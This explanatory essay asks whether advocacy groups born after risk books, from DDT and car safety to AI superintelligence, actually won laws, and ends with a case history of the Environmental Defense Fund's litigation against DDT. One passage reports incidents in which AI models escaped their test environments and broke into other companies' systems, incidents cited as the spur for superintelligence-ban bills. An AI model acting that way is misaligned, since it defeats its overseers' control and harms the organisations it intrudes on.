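# Advocacy organizations that followed risk books, and whether they turned warnings into law

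## The claim, the terms and the order of events

An advocacy organization is a non-profit body that tries to change law or policy by lobbying, litigation, publicity or organizing members. A risk book warns general readers of a danger from a technology, product or trend and calls for action against it. Some of the best-known advocacy organizations in the United States have a risk book in their early history. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) warned about pesticides, and a few years later the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) began campaigning against one of them, DDT. Ralph Nader attacked the design of American cars in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) and later founded several dozen citizen groups. Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford entomologist, published *The Population Bomb* in 1968 and co-founded Zero Population Growth (ZPG), which campaigned for smaller families.

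Artificial intelligence now has similar books and groups. PauseAI and ControlAI campaign against the development of artificial superintelligence, roughly AI that exceeds human cognitive ability in most domains. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warned that such an AI would wipe out humanity. In September 2026, legislators in London and Washington introduced bills to ban superintelligence.

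### The claim

People who tell these stories tend to describe one chain of events in which a book alarms its readers, some of those readers form an organization, and the organization obtains the law. Ehrlich seems to have had the first half in mind. According to Time's *Here's When Americans Really Started to Panic About Overpopulation* (2016), he hoped to repeat the success of *Silent Spring* in catalysing a movement, this time for population control. Anyone who believes the whole chain has a reason to put money and effort into the organization, because the law would depend on it.

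Short histories of these groups usually cover only part of the chain. Bollier (1997), in the Ralph Nader entry in the *Encyclopedia of the Consumer Movement*, traces a series of "landmark laws" on car safety to a scandal. General Motors had hired private detectives to dig up material against Nader, and a Senate subcommittee called in the company's president to explain and apologize. Nader's organizations appear only later in the account. (Bollier is sympathetic to Nader, one of whose centres had published an earlier book of his.) An online calendar of environmental history, *This Day in History*, credits EDF with stopping indiscriminate DDT spraying where petitions and legislative hearings had failed, so the success it describes came outside the legislative route. *Time* had concluded by 1972 that it was unclear how much credit ZPG could take for declining family sizes, which were a change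 in behaviour rather than in law.

### Four ways to obtain a law

"Obtained the law" can mean at least four things, and the evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

An organization may help to pass a statute by drafting the text, finding sponsors or winning votes. The following sections use "legislative follow-through" to mean all the work between public alarm and a working law. ControlAI did the drafting in Britain. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* page describes a bill that the group wrote with support from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, for sympathetic lawmakers to introduce. Testing the claim would mean finding out whether the text or the vote would have been different without the group. Knowing who wrote the bill partly answers this for the text but not for the vote.

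An organization may instead force an agency to act under an existing statute, which requires no vote in Congress. The group petitions the agency, sues it, or embarrasses it into using powers it has left idle. Nader's campaign for airbags included a gentler version of this. Bollier reports that Nader persuaded the federal government's purchasing agency to require airbags in part of its own fleet, and that this finally convinced the carmakers to accept them.

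Advocacy groups also enforce and defend laws after they pass, by suing violators, answering industry's challenges in court and opposing repeal. Histories built around famous votes will probably undercount groups that were good at defence, because keeping a law from being weakened doesn't produce a date and a roll call as passing one does.

Lastly, an organization may keep attention on an issue even when it has little chance of getting a law passed. British private members' bills, which come from members of Parliament who are not ministers, often serve this purpose. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, a law firm's briefing, notes that such bills very rarely become law because they lack parliamentary time and government support. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes them as a way to raise awareness and press the government.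 Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced the superintelligence bill, was fairly open about this aim, writing beforehand that the bill would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep". UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists it twelfth of 28 private members' bills due for second reading, the first debate on a bill's principle, on Friday 13 November 2026. The Commons usually gets through only a few of them in a day.

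Keeping an issue alive is the easiest of these achievements to claim and the hardest to check, because campaigners can credit almost any later law to their earlier campaigning. For example, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills before the US Congress in early December. All three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. If Congress passes one of them, supporters of an outright ban may say that their demand made the milder bill look moderate. They may be right, but showing it would take evidence from the legislators who changed their minds or a comparison with a place where nobody demanded a ban.

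### Terms

Lobbying means trying to influence legislation by contacting lawmakers and their staff or by urging the public to contact them. Public-interest litigation means suing to change policy for the public at large rather than to win damages. A US federal court will hear such a suit only if the plaintiff has standing, which is a sufficient stake in the case. Some statutes also allow citizen suits, in which private people or groups may sue a violator or an agency that fails in its duty.

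A statute is a law that a legislature passes. An administrative order is a decision that an agency makes using powers a statute has already given it. In June 1972 the Environmental Protection Agency used an existing pesticide statute to cancel nearly all remaining uses of DDT in the United States. Congress never passed a DDT ban. An order binds the companies it covers, as a statute would, but to get one, campaigners have to persuade officials and judges. Winning an order therefore shows little about whether a group could win a majority in Congress.

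Most American advocacy organizations fall into one of two tax categories, named after paragraphs of the tax code. Donors to a 501(c)(3) organization can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but the organization cannot make lobbying a substantial part of its work. A 501(c)(4) organization can lobby without that limit, but its donors get no deduction. Suing an agency or petitioning it for a new rule does not count toward the lobbying limit.

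Artificial superintelligence has no settled legal meaning. The British bill defines it by the harm a system could do. The system must be able to seriously damage the country's security through its capacity to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities", according to the text quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that the American bill covers AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, and separately AI that can take actions that could destroy or disempower humanity. As written, the British ban could therefore exclude a system that outdoes people at nearly every mental task.

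### The dates

The chain requires the book to come before the organization and the organization before the law. Dates alone can refute it in a given case but cannot confirm it.

| Case | Book | Organization | Law, order or bill | Actual order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDT | *Silent Spring*, 1962 | Environmental Defense Fund, October 1967 | Federal order against most uses of DDT, June 1972 | Book, organization, administrative order |
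| Car safety | *Unsafe at Any Speed*, 1965 | Nader's main groups, from about 1970 | National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, September 1966 | Book, statute, organizations |
| Population | *The Population Bomb*, 1968 | Zero Population Growth, 1968 | No statute to limit population growth | Book and organization in the same year, no statute |
| Nuclear and other technology | No founding book | Union of Concerned Scientists, 1969 | No single law at issue | Organization without a book |
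| Superintelligence | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025 | PauseAI and ControlAI, 2023 | UK bill, 8 September 2026; US bills, 23 and 24 September 2026 | Organizations, book, bills |

Accounts disagree on several of these dates, and some of the differences would change the order of events. *This Day in History* dates EDF's incorporation to 6 October 1967 but places its success against DDT spraying in the mid-1960s, which cannot be right because EDF did not yet exist. The discrepancy arises because some of EDF's founders had sued over DDT on Long Island in 1966, and the organization grew out of that lawsuit. Bollier dates Public Citizen, the largest of Nader's membership groups, to 1972, while the group itself gives 1971. This difference doesn't affect the order, since the car-safety act had already passed in 1966. The act also came before Nader recruited law students in 1968 to investigate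 the Federal Trade Commission.

The Standard gives the formal dates of the American AI bill as 23 September for S. 5493, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the Senate, and 24 September for H.R. 10538, which Representative Greg Casar introduced in the House. The Associated Press story in the *Los Angeles Times*, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), also reports that the two men unveiled the text on the 23rd. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) says Sanders introduced it on 3 September, which would put it ahead of the British bill, but that was an announcement, and Pinsent Masons, writing after Sobel's speech of 8 September, still only expected the American bill. The British date is firmer, because UK Parliament lists the motion in its business for 8 September. It was a Ten Minute Rule motion, which lets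 a backbencher make a short case for a new law, as *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) explains. "Introduced" therefore means much less here than it would for a government bill, and the government has said that it does not support this one.

No row of the table contains the full sequence of book, organization and statute. DDT comes closest. EDF was founded five years after the book, and a federal decision followed about five years later, but it was an administrative order rather than a statute. The case history covers whether EDF brought about that decision.

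In car safety, which people probably cite as often as DDT, the law came before the organizations. Congress acted within a year of Nader's book, some years before he had any substantial organizations. Nader himself pressed for the act, so one could defend a different claim, that an author helped by a scandal can move Congress without an organization. His later groups may also have enforced or defended the act, but they formed too late to help pass it.

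Each book has to be paired with a law on the subject it warned about, because someone who may pick any later law on any subject will always find one that fits. A defender of the chain could object that the table uses the wrong laws, since Nader's groups did help pass later statutes. Bollier gives them a critical role in the 1974 amendments to the Freedom of Information Act, which opened government records to the public. The groups existed before those amendments, but *Unsafe at Any Speed* is about cars. Matching by subject still takes some judgment, since a book on pesticides can plausibly be linked to many environmental laws.

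ZPG was founded in the same year its book was published, and public attention came quickly. Time reports some 2 million sales, more than 100 campus chapters, and a 1969 message to Congress by President Nixon that led to a federal commission on population growth. The commission could study and recommend but not legislate. Two legal changes had made smaller families easier before the book appeared. The federal government approved the contraceptive pill in 1960, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Griswold v. Connecticut* in 1965 that states could not bar married couples from using contraception. The table includes the Union of Concerned Scientists, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for comparison because it is a lasting organization that did not grow out of a risk book.

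In the AI case, the organizations are about two years older than Yudkowsky and Soares's book, so its readers cannot have founded them, though they may have joined or given money. The bills came a year after the book and within weeks of reports that AI models had escaped their test environments and broken into other companies' systems. MeriTalk reports that Sanders's office cited those incidents as the reason for the legislation. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible incident that draws public and official attention to a danger. The 1966 incident involving General Motors detectives was another. In both cases, the legislation came soon after a focusing event, which may have prompted it rather than the book or an organization.

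The table also has a selection bias that better dates would not fix. Its five cases are ones people still talk about, most of them because they involve a well-known book or a surviving organization. It omits risk books that nobody organized around and dangers that legislatures dealt with without any book. Readers therefore cannot use it to estimate what share of risk books lead to an organization or a law.

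## Theories of why readers organize and what organizations add

A best-selling risk book worries many people within a few months, and it may seem natural that some of them would form an organization. Political scientists once had a similar theory, which Walker (1983), in *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, attributes to David Truman. Truman argued in 1951 that people with a common grievance become aware of one another, grow more concerned and eventually form an association. Their opponents may then form one too.

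Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests" unless the group is small or some special device makes them contribute. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes that this claim soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

### A million readers

Suppose a book persuades a million readers that a product is dangerous. A law restricting the product would be worth $50 to each of them. A $5 million campaign would raise the law's chance of passing from zero to one half, with each dollar adding equally to that chance. If every reader gave $5, each would get an expected benefit of $25.

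One reader's $5 is a millionth of the budget, so it raises the chance of the law by half a millionth. The law is worth $50 to her, so her expected return is a four-hundredth of a cent. The same $5 brings all the readers together an expected $25, but she gets only a millionth of that. She also gets her $50 if other people win the law without her. A purely self-interested reader therefore keeps her money, and since every reader faces the same calculation, nobody pays.

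The product's makers, by contrast, can each have reason to spend money even if the others do nothing. Suppose there are three makers and the law would cost each one $15 million. Their combined loss of $45 million is less than the readers would gain. If the makers' money is as effective against the law as the readers' money is for it, a firm that spends $1 million against an active campaign cuts the law's chance of passing by ten percentage points and saves an expected $1.5 million. Each firm would therefore spend the money even if the other two spent nothing. Melnick, a political scientist at Boston College, similarly describes clean air as bringing a small gain to each of a great many citizens and heavy costs to relatively few companies.

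Olson's argument depends on readers being self-interested. In the example, a reader has good reason to give if she values a dollar to other readers at more than 20 cents to herself, and many people do give to causes. The safest version of his point is probably that only a small share of readers will pay or work. The argument may also be weaker for some books than for others. A reader would need a personal stake of $10 million to give for selfish reasons, which is absurd for most consumer hazards but perhaps not for someone who thinks the law would save her life. Some kinds of help are also less of a burden than giving $5. Signing an online petition takes a few seconds, so a cause can have an enormous petition and a tiny budget without contradicting Olson.

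Olson thought that large organizations overcame the free-rider problem either by coercion, as unions did with compulsory dues, or by selling members something that outsiders couldn't get. Two linked associations for retired people, one of them the American Association of Retired Persons, grew from about 750,000 members in 1965 to 13 million in 1979, which Walker attributes to their insurance, discounts and tours. Groups built around a cause seldom rely on such benefits. Only about 15 percent of the citizen groups Walker surveyed offered insurance, and commissions and personal services brought in around 1 percent of their revenue. These groups also couldn't force anyone to join, yet hundreds of them existed, so they must have had other sources of money.

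### Patrons

Walker argued that outsiders funded advocacy groups. In 1980 and 1981 he sent questionnaires to 913 national associations that were open to members and concerned with public policy, and he got 564 usable replies. Of these, 117 came from citizen groups, which anyone could join regardless of occupation. He compared them with other types of associations, including those whose members worked mainly in profit-making business.

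| | Business-sector groups | Citizen groups |
|---|---|---|
| Received outside money to start | 33.9% | 89.0% |
| *Share of 1980 revenue from:* | | |
| Members' dues | 76.8% | 36.3% |
| Publications and conferences | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| Gifts from individuals | 1.0% | 17.2% |
| Foundations | 0.2% | 12.8% |
| Government | 1.2% | 8.9% |
| Other associations | 0.5% | 4.0% |

A patron, in this literature, is a foundation, wealthy donor or institution that pays for an advocacy organization before members' dues can. Citizen groups need patrons because their potential members are scattered and mostly strangers to each other, so the groups must hire staff to recruit members before any dues come in. Individual donors took the most risks. Among citizen groups founded after 1945, 68 percent had start-up gifts from individuals and 39 percent had foundation grants.

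Patrons also tended to keep funding a group, which gave them some influence over it. Students for a Democratic Society, the radical student organization, had more than 20,000 dues-paying members in 1966, but its main income came from United Auto Workers grants. When the union ended the grants, the group's staff and central office collapsed almost immediately.

Walker acknowledged that his survey reached only groups that still existed in 1980. He reported that most groups from the civil rights and peace movements that failed to find patrons had disappeared, but he had no count of them. Patrons may also have picked groups that were going to succeed anyway. The "citizen group" category was broad, including veterans' associations as well as environmental campaigns, but the survey left out public-interest law firms. The figures are good evidence that surviving citizen groups usually had outside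 help at the start, but weaker evidence that they survived because of it.

Walker also concluded that major laws had produced some advocacy groups, which bears on who deserves credit for those laws. More than half of the 46 groups for the elderly in his study formed after 1965, the year Congress created Medicare and passed the Older Americans Act. New groups also followed major laws in education, mass transportation and environmental protection. A new program creates officials who want allies, grants that groups can apply for and rules that somebody needs to monitor. Nader's organizations, which formed after the car-safety act, may therefore be less unusual than they seem.

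### Members who never meet

The sociologists McCarthy and Zald (1977) argued in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* that most societies contain enough discontent at any time to supply many movements, so discontent explains little about which movements appear. Money, labour and organization explain more. They distinguished between people who would benefit directly from a movement's success and "conscience" supporters, who contribute without expecting such a benefit. Many supporters are isolated from one another, and the organization reaches them by mail or through the media.

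An organization of this sort doesn't need its members to meet or to do much beyond sending cheques. A few paid professionals choose the issues and run the campaign. Readers of a risk book are good prospects for its fundraising, since they have already shown an interest in the subject and mostly don't know each other. Walker noted that cheap direct mail and long-distance telephone lines had made people like them much easier to reach.

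Funding from isolated supporters may also affect who appears in public. One of the eleven hypotheses in *Resource mobilization and social movements*, as quoted on AcaWiki, is that when groups funded this way recruit people who stand to benefit, they tend to do so for strategic purposes rather than organizational work. For instance, a group might bring an injured consumer to a hearing but not hire them.

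Jenkins (1983), in *Resource mobilization theory and the study of social movements*, critically assessed this picture of professionals assembling movements from strangers, and argued that whether people mobilize depends mainly on how well organized they already are. On that view, a book's scattered readers are hard to mobilize, and an organization is more likely to start with founders who already worked together. The Environmental Defense Fund, which grew out of the Long Island lawsuit, seems to fit Jenkins better at its start, though it may have come to fit McCarthy and Zald once it was raising money nationally.

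### Fading alarm and lasting institutions

If an organization forms, with a patron and a mailing list, its value depends a good deal on what happens after the public loses interest.

Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, expected the public to lose interest quite soon. He described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. In the first, the pre-problem stage, some experts are alarmed by a bad condition but few other people have noticed it. In the second, the public discovers the problem and is alarmed, but is optimistic that the country can fix it quickly. In the third, people realize what a solution would cost, and that the problem comes partly from arrangements that benefit millions of them (his example was the car, which causes smog and congestion but also takes people where they want to go). In the fourth, interest declines as some people grow discouraged, others feel threatened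 and the rest get bored. In the fifth, the post-problem stage, the problem remains largely unsolved and interest revives only occasionally.

A successful risk book belongs to the alarmed-discovery stage. An organization formed in response therefore starts near the peak of public attention, when volunteers and donors are easiest to find, and soon has to manage with fewer of them.

Downs thought only some problems went through the cycle. These usually hurt a minority much more than the majority, arose from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful few, and did not stay exciting for long. A warning about human extinction is hard to classify this way. The danger would fall on everyone, which should help to hold attention, but nobody is suffering from it yet, which probably doesn't help.

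The main rival account is Baumgartner and Jones's *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993, second edition 2010). They compared policies such as nuclear power, smoking and car safety over long periods and found long stretches of stability interrupted by short bursts of rapid change. During a burst, "waves of enthusiasm" spread through the political system, and politicians create new institutions, often with little serious opposition. Attention then moves on, but the institutions can remain for decades, and they determine who can take part in decisions.

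The stable periods depend on what Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly, which combines an institution that limits access to decisions with an idea that makes the arrangement look good, such as progress or economic growth. Challengers break a monopoly by changing the idea, and they don't have to convert their opponents to do it. If they can persuade people that a pesticide is a poison rather than a triumph of modern farming, committees, agencies and courts that had left the subject alone may start to claim jurisdiction over it. A risk book could plausibly do that persuading.

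Baumgartner and Jones agree with Downs that institutions outlast public alarm, but they disagree about how much those institutions achieve when few people are watching. Downs wrote that institutions and programs from the period of alarm "almost always persist", and that a problem that has been through the cycle gets more attention afterwards than one the public has never discovered. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, the federal anti-poverty agency, which was still running programs after poverty had faded as an issue, though a successor agency replaced it in 1975. He thought that such institutions often had "some impact", but far too little money to solve the problem. Baumgartner and Jones argue that the institutions largely determine policy in the decades when public attention is low.

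*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) used changes in federal government organizations as a measure of activity and found that it peaked during the height of public concern or just afterwards. Governments therefore seem to build institutions while people are alarmed, but counting changes in agencies doesn't measure whether the agencies accomplished anything. Resources for the Future, an environmental research institute, reviewed a decade of polls and found that pollution had largely dropped off people's lists of the biggest problems but that support for environmental protection had lasted. If that is typical, voters who pay less attention to a problem would not necessarily accept the repeal of laws that address it.

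Both accounts are mainly about government bodies, so applying them to advocacy organizations takes a further step. An agency has a legal mandate and usually a budget from Congress, whereas a private group must keep raising money after its cause has gone out of fashion. Patrons may be able to support it through that period. The two kinds of body may also need each other. A law passed during the years of alarm may give citizens a right to sue or to comment on proposed rules, but those rights are of little use unless someone is still paying lawyers and scientists ten years later. An organization could therefore matter a great deal to a law that it did nothing to pass. But Baumgartner and Jones's argument also implies a risk for campaigners, because a later burst of attention can destroy these institutions.

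### Entrepreneurs and timing

Olson's argument implies that laws which help many people at the expense of a few companies should rarely pass. Yet the United States passed many consumer, pollution and workplace-safety laws in the 1960s and 1970s. The political scientist James Q. Wilson offered an explanation, most fully in the concluding chapter of *The Politics of Regulation* (1980).

Wilson sorted policies into four types by how widely their benefits and burdens are spread. In client politics, a few people gain and many bear the burden, as with a subsidy, so the beneficiaries lobby and hardly anyone resists. In majoritarian politics, both benefits and burdens are spread widely, and in interest-group politics, organized minorities stand on both sides. In entrepreneurial politics, many people gain a little and a few lose a lot, as in the example of the million readers. Such a law needs a policy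 entrepreneur, who may be a legislator, staff member or outsider, and who works to get one issue onto the agenda and into law. The entrepreneur may expose a scandal or exploit a crisis, put opponents on the defensive and tie the bill to something nobody wants to oppose, such as children's health. Wilson's standard example was the 1966 auto-safety act, with Nader as the entrepreneur.

An entrepreneur of this kind represents an unorganized public and may not need an organization. If Wilson is right about the typical case, donors who want a first law might do better to back a talented individual or a congressional investigation than to build a membership.

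John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) gives more weight to timing. It treats problems, proposed solutions and political conditions as three "streams" that move largely independently. Specialists may work on a solution for years before anyone in power cares about the problem. Occasionally the streams come together, perhaps after an election or an accident, and a "policy window" opens in which legislators will take up a proposal they had ignored. Policy entrepreneurs then try to attach their solution to whatever problem has legislators' attention.

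A focusing event can push a problem up the agenda in days, but writing a workable bill and finding sponsors takes much longer, and the window for passing it tends to close quickly. In Kingdon's account, the job of organizations is therefore to have a text and some allies ready before the incident happens. They would deserve some credit for what the law says and less for when it passed. Baumgartner and Jones think his model fits best when legislators are considering a new principle, so it would fit a first law on a newly recognized danger better than later amendments and enforcement.

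Both explanations are easier to apply in hindsight than to test. A historian who looks for an entrepreneur behind a successful law will usually find one, and few people write about the equally energetic campaigners whose bills died. Similarly, people tend to call an incident a "window" only after a law has passed. A fair test has to include entrepreneurs who failed and alarming incidents that led to no law.

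### Predictions

| Theory | Prediction for a group that followed a risk book | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Olson | Few readers pay or work; far more do things that cost almost nothing | A large share of readers pay dues and get no services in return |
| Walker | Large outside gifts arrive before dues can cover the costs | The group lives on small dues from the start and lasts |
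| McCarthy and Zald | Paid staff run the campaign and most members only send money | Members do most of the work through local chapters |
| Downs | Support and victories shrink within a few years of the alarm | Victories continue at a similar rate after public attention falls |
| Baumgartner and Jones | Institutions from the years of alarm go on shaping policy, and give the group openings, long afterwards | Those institutions stop mattering once attention moves on |
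| Wilson | A first law depends on an individual who dramatizes the danger, with or without a group | Steady work by a membership group passes the law without any such person |
| Kingdon | The law follows a focusing event or political change and uses a proposal that already existed | The law passes with no change in problem or politics, after lobbying alone |

More than one of these predictions can be true of the same case. A patron might pay for the staff who draft a bill, and an accident might then get it passed. Downs conflicts most sharply with Baumgartner and Jones, but an organization's survival cannot settle that conflict, because Downs also expected much of what people built during the alarm to persist. It is more useful to compare the date of each victory with the dates when the public was paying attention, and to look for reasons to think the victory would not have happened without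 the group.

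## Case history: the Environmental Defense Fund and DDT

DDT is a synthetic insecticide that American farmers, foresters and mosquito-control officers used heavily after the Second World War. It was cheap, and it broke down so slowly that it built up in soil, water and the bodies of fish and birds. EPA's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975) estimates that the United States used about 1.35 billion pounds of it in the thirty years before the federal order of June 1972.

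How much credit the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) deserves for that order depends on whether, without EDF, the government would have opened a formal case against DDT and decided it the same way.

### A bird survey and a newspaper letter

In 1957, before Rachel Carson wrote about DDT, the ornithologist Robert Cushman Murphy and other Long Island landowners sued to stop the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) from spraying it from aircraft to control the gypsy moth.

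Charles Wurster, a chemist who became EDF's chief scientist, first got involved with DDT through a local petition. According to Diamond (2023), in *Charles Wurster, scientist who battled to ban pesticide DDT, dies at 92*, he signed it at a party in Hanover, New Hampshire, in December 1962, while a researcher at Dartmouth College. The petition asked the town to stop spraying its elms with DDT because a local conservationist said the spray was killing birds. Town officials dismissed it, so Wurster, his then wife and two colleagues counted birds before and after the spraying of April 1963. Within several weeks they had 151 dead birds from Hanover and 10 from a comparison area across the river. Hanover switched to a less persistent insecticide in 1964.

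Wurster moved to Stony Brook, on Long Island, in 1965 and joined a group of scientists who met monthly in a living room to discuss environmental problems. He told the story in *DDT wars and the birth of EDF* (2015), an Environmental Defense Fund interview for its members. The Suffolk County Mosquito Control Commission was spraying DDT on the salt marshes, and the local ospreys' eggs were breaking in the nest. The group assigned Wurster to write to a newspaper about it. On the night his letter appeared in 1966, the lawyer Victor Yannacone telephoned him. Yannacone was already suing the commission over a fish kill in a lake and wanted scientists to testify.

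The scientists wrote affidavits, and a few weeks later a state trial court temporarily barred the commission from using DDT. Wurster recalled that residents had spent ten years writing to editors and congressmen without result. The commission had no biologist to answer the scientists, and the judge kept the injunction in place for a year before dismissing the case.

Accounts of the dismissal differ. Wurster said that the judge found the plaintiffs had no standing to sue. Audubon's *The Real Story Behind the War Against DDT*, a review of Wurster's memoir, says that the judge left the decision to county legislators. Both may be right, since a judge could deny standing and also say that the matter belongs to the legislature. According to Wurster, nobody sprayed DDT on Long Island again. The founders concluded that a lawsuit could stop spraying even if they lost it.

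*Silent Spring* played a smaller part in these events than the usual story suggests. Wurster said he had read the book by the time of the Long Island meetings, but did not say whether he had read it before the bird survey in Hanover. The Hanover petition circulated within a few months of the book's publication, so the book may well have influenced whoever wrote the petition. But the motives Wurster described came from what he and his colleagues saw themselves, such as a convulsing robin that a student brought to his laboratory. The people who went to court were mostly scientists who already met regularly, as Jenkins's theory would predict, and they found their lawyer through a letter about mosquito spraying.

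The book probably mattered more through its effect on the public and on officials. According to Audubon's review, the debate that followed led President Kennedy to order a scientific inquiry. His Science Advisory Committee issued its report in May 1963, four years before EDF was founded. It was the first of four government studies that recommended phasing out DDT.

### An organization without members

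The Long Island group first tried to get an established organization to do the work. In September 1967, according to Audubon, its members went to the National Audubon Society's convention in Atlantic City and asked the society to join their fight. Roland Clement, a vice-president, supported the idea, but other leaders did not. The group incorporated EDF the following month, which it might not have done if the society had agreed.

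Wurster counted ten people at the signing, in a borrowed conference room at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Stony Brook University's *Environmental Defense Fund Archive* lists nine founding trustees, including Wurster, Yannacone and his wife, Carol. Time (1969) credited Yannacone with organizing the group.

In the Environmental Defense Fund interview, Wurster said that EDF began with "no organization, office, staff, members or bylaws". When people started sending money, the founders didn't know how to account for it. Their first office, above the Stony Brook post office, had a staff of three. According to the university's archival history, EDF set up formal membership and fundraising only in 1970. By then it had already fought cases in the states and petitioned the federal government, so dues from formal members cannot have paid for those cases.

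That order of events is consistent with Walker's findings on patrons, but neither Wurster nor the archival history gives the amounts or sources of the money, so they do not show that EDF depended on a foundation or a wealthy donor. The founders also worked on the cases after their day jobs, supplying a good deal of expert labour that EDF would otherwise have had to buy. In that sense, the universities and laboratories that employed them may have been unintentional patrons. EDF's mass support came later, and Diamond reports that by 2023 it had more than 3 million members and $300 million a year in donations.

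### The state cases

In its prospectus of about 1970, EDF claimed that scientific knowledge had far more effect on policy as testimony from a witness stand than in journals or advisory panels. The group tested this in the states first. According to Stony Brook University, its lawyers argued pesticide cases in Michigan and Wisconsin, seeking bans on DDT and two other insecticides, aldrin and dieldrin.

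The Wisconsin hearing was the larger confrontation and lasted nearly six months. Wurster and other scientists testified that eagles, ospreys and falcons ate contaminated fish and other animals and then laid eggs too thin-shelled to survive. In 1970 the state's lawmakers and regulators concluded that DDT was a pollutant and should be banned.

Much of the eggshell evidence was newer than *Silent Spring*. Wurster described a *Nature* study in which a scientist in England measured peregrine falcon eggs in museum collections. Shell thickness had stayed constant from 1900 until 1947, soon after DDT came into worldwide use, and then fell by 18 percent. The timing alone did not prove that DDT was responsible. Researchers in Maryland then fed one group of kestrels as much DDT as the birds would meet in the wild and another group clean food. The first group laid eggs with shells 15 percent thinner.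 EDF therefore brought regulators a stronger case about birds than Carson could have made in 1962.

### How the government cancels a pesticide

Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), a company could not ship a pesticide across state lines unless the government had registered it. The Department of Agriculture registered pesticides until December 1970, when the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took over. Until 1964, the department had to register even a product that failed the safety standard if the maker insisted. It registered such products "under protest" and reported the violation for possible prosecution, while the product stayed on the market.

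Congress replaced that system in 1964 with a procedure for cancelling registrations:

1. The government sends the company a notice of cancellation.
2. The company may ask for a scientific advisory committee, a public hearing or both, and may go on selling the product in the meantime.
3. The head of the agency issues a final order that cancels the registration or keeps it.
4. Anyone whom the order adversely affects may ask a federal appeals court to review it.

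The government could also stop shipments immediately through an emergency power called suspension, but only to prevent an "imminent hazard to the public".

The 1964 amendment put the burden of proving safety on the manufacturer, which in theory gave opponents of DDT a large advantage. But only the government could start the process, by sending a notice, and until it did, the manufacturer didn't have to prove anything. Most of EDF's federal litigation tried to make the government send that notice.

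Congress had created this opening two years after *Silent Spring* and three years before EDF was incorporated. EDF's use of it fits Baumgartner and Jones's account of institutions that remain after public alarm fades.

### The petition and the two rulings

On 31 October 1969, EDF, the Sierra Club, the National Audubon Society and the West Michigan Environmental Action Council petitioned USDA to send cancellation notices for every DDT product. They also asked the department to suspend the products until the proceedings ended. In a parallel petition, EDF asked the Department of Health, Education and Welfare to allow no DDT residue on food crops.

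USDA responded in November by starting to cancel four uses, which Environmental Law Reporter's *Toward a Noisier Spring* (1974) described as "all insignificant". The department invited comments on the rest and did nothing about suspension. In February 1970 the Environmental Defense Fund (1970) wrote to scientists, mainly those who had done relevant research, and asked them to send comments so that USDA would not hear mostly from pesticide companies. The letter, which Wurster signed, warned that officials would call every use "essential" and "phase out" DDT for decades while spraying continued.

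The petitioners also took USDA to the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia (the D.C. Circuit). The department replied that they had no standing and that it had not yet made a final decision for a court to review. The court rejected both arguments in *Environmental Defense Fund, Incorporated v. Hardin* on 28 May 1970. Congress had considered limiting court review to companies with registrations or applications but decided against it. The judges compared people who absorb pesticide residues, "however unwillingly", with consumers of any regulated product, and held that a membership association could represent their interest. EDF was only setting up its formal membership that year, so having Audubon and the Sierra Club as fellow petitioners may have helped.

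The court reasoned that if DDT was as dangerous as the petitioners alleged, ignoring a request for emergency action did the same harm as refusing it. It treated USDA's silence on suspension as a refusal and told the department to decide again and give reasons. On the same day, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Environmental Defense Fund v. Finch* (1970), the court found that the food-residue petition contained enough data to trigger the health department's statutory duty, but neither ruling required a ban on DDT.

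In June, Secretary of Agriculture Clifford Hardin explained why he refused to suspend any uses of DDT. He accepted that large doses had caused cancer in test animals and that DDT was toxic to certain birds, bees and fish. He also found that it had important uses against disease and crop pests. He concluded that its use should shrink gradually while the department studied which uses were essential.

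The court returned to the case on 7 January 1971 in *Environmental Defense Fund, Incorporated et al., Petitioners, v. William D. Ruckelshaus* (Bazelon, 1971), known as *EDF v. Ruckelshaus*. Chief Judge David Bazelon's opinion relied heavily on Hardin's own findings. Bazelon read the statute as requiring a cancellation notice whenever there was a "substantial question" about a pesticide's safety. Hardin's statement showed that he thought there was such a question and wanted to study it further. Bazelon held that this study belonged in the procedure Congress had created, with its scientific committee and public hearing. The government could still decide at the end of that procedure that DDT's benefits outweighed its risks, but it could not use those benefits as a reason never to start it.

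The court ordered notices for all remaining uses of DDT, in effect requiring a hearing without deciding the outcome. Judge Robb dissented, complaining that the court was "undertaking to manage the Department of Agriculture".

By then EPA had taken over pesticide regulation, so its administrator, William Ruckelshaus, had to carry out the order. EPA issued the notices on 15 January, eight days after the ruling. According to a later summary by an EPA hearing examiner, the preamble cited the court's decision, scientists' concerns and recent official restrictions. In its own history, EPA says it acted "under a court order" after EDF's suit. This is unusually direct evidence that an organization caused a particular government action.

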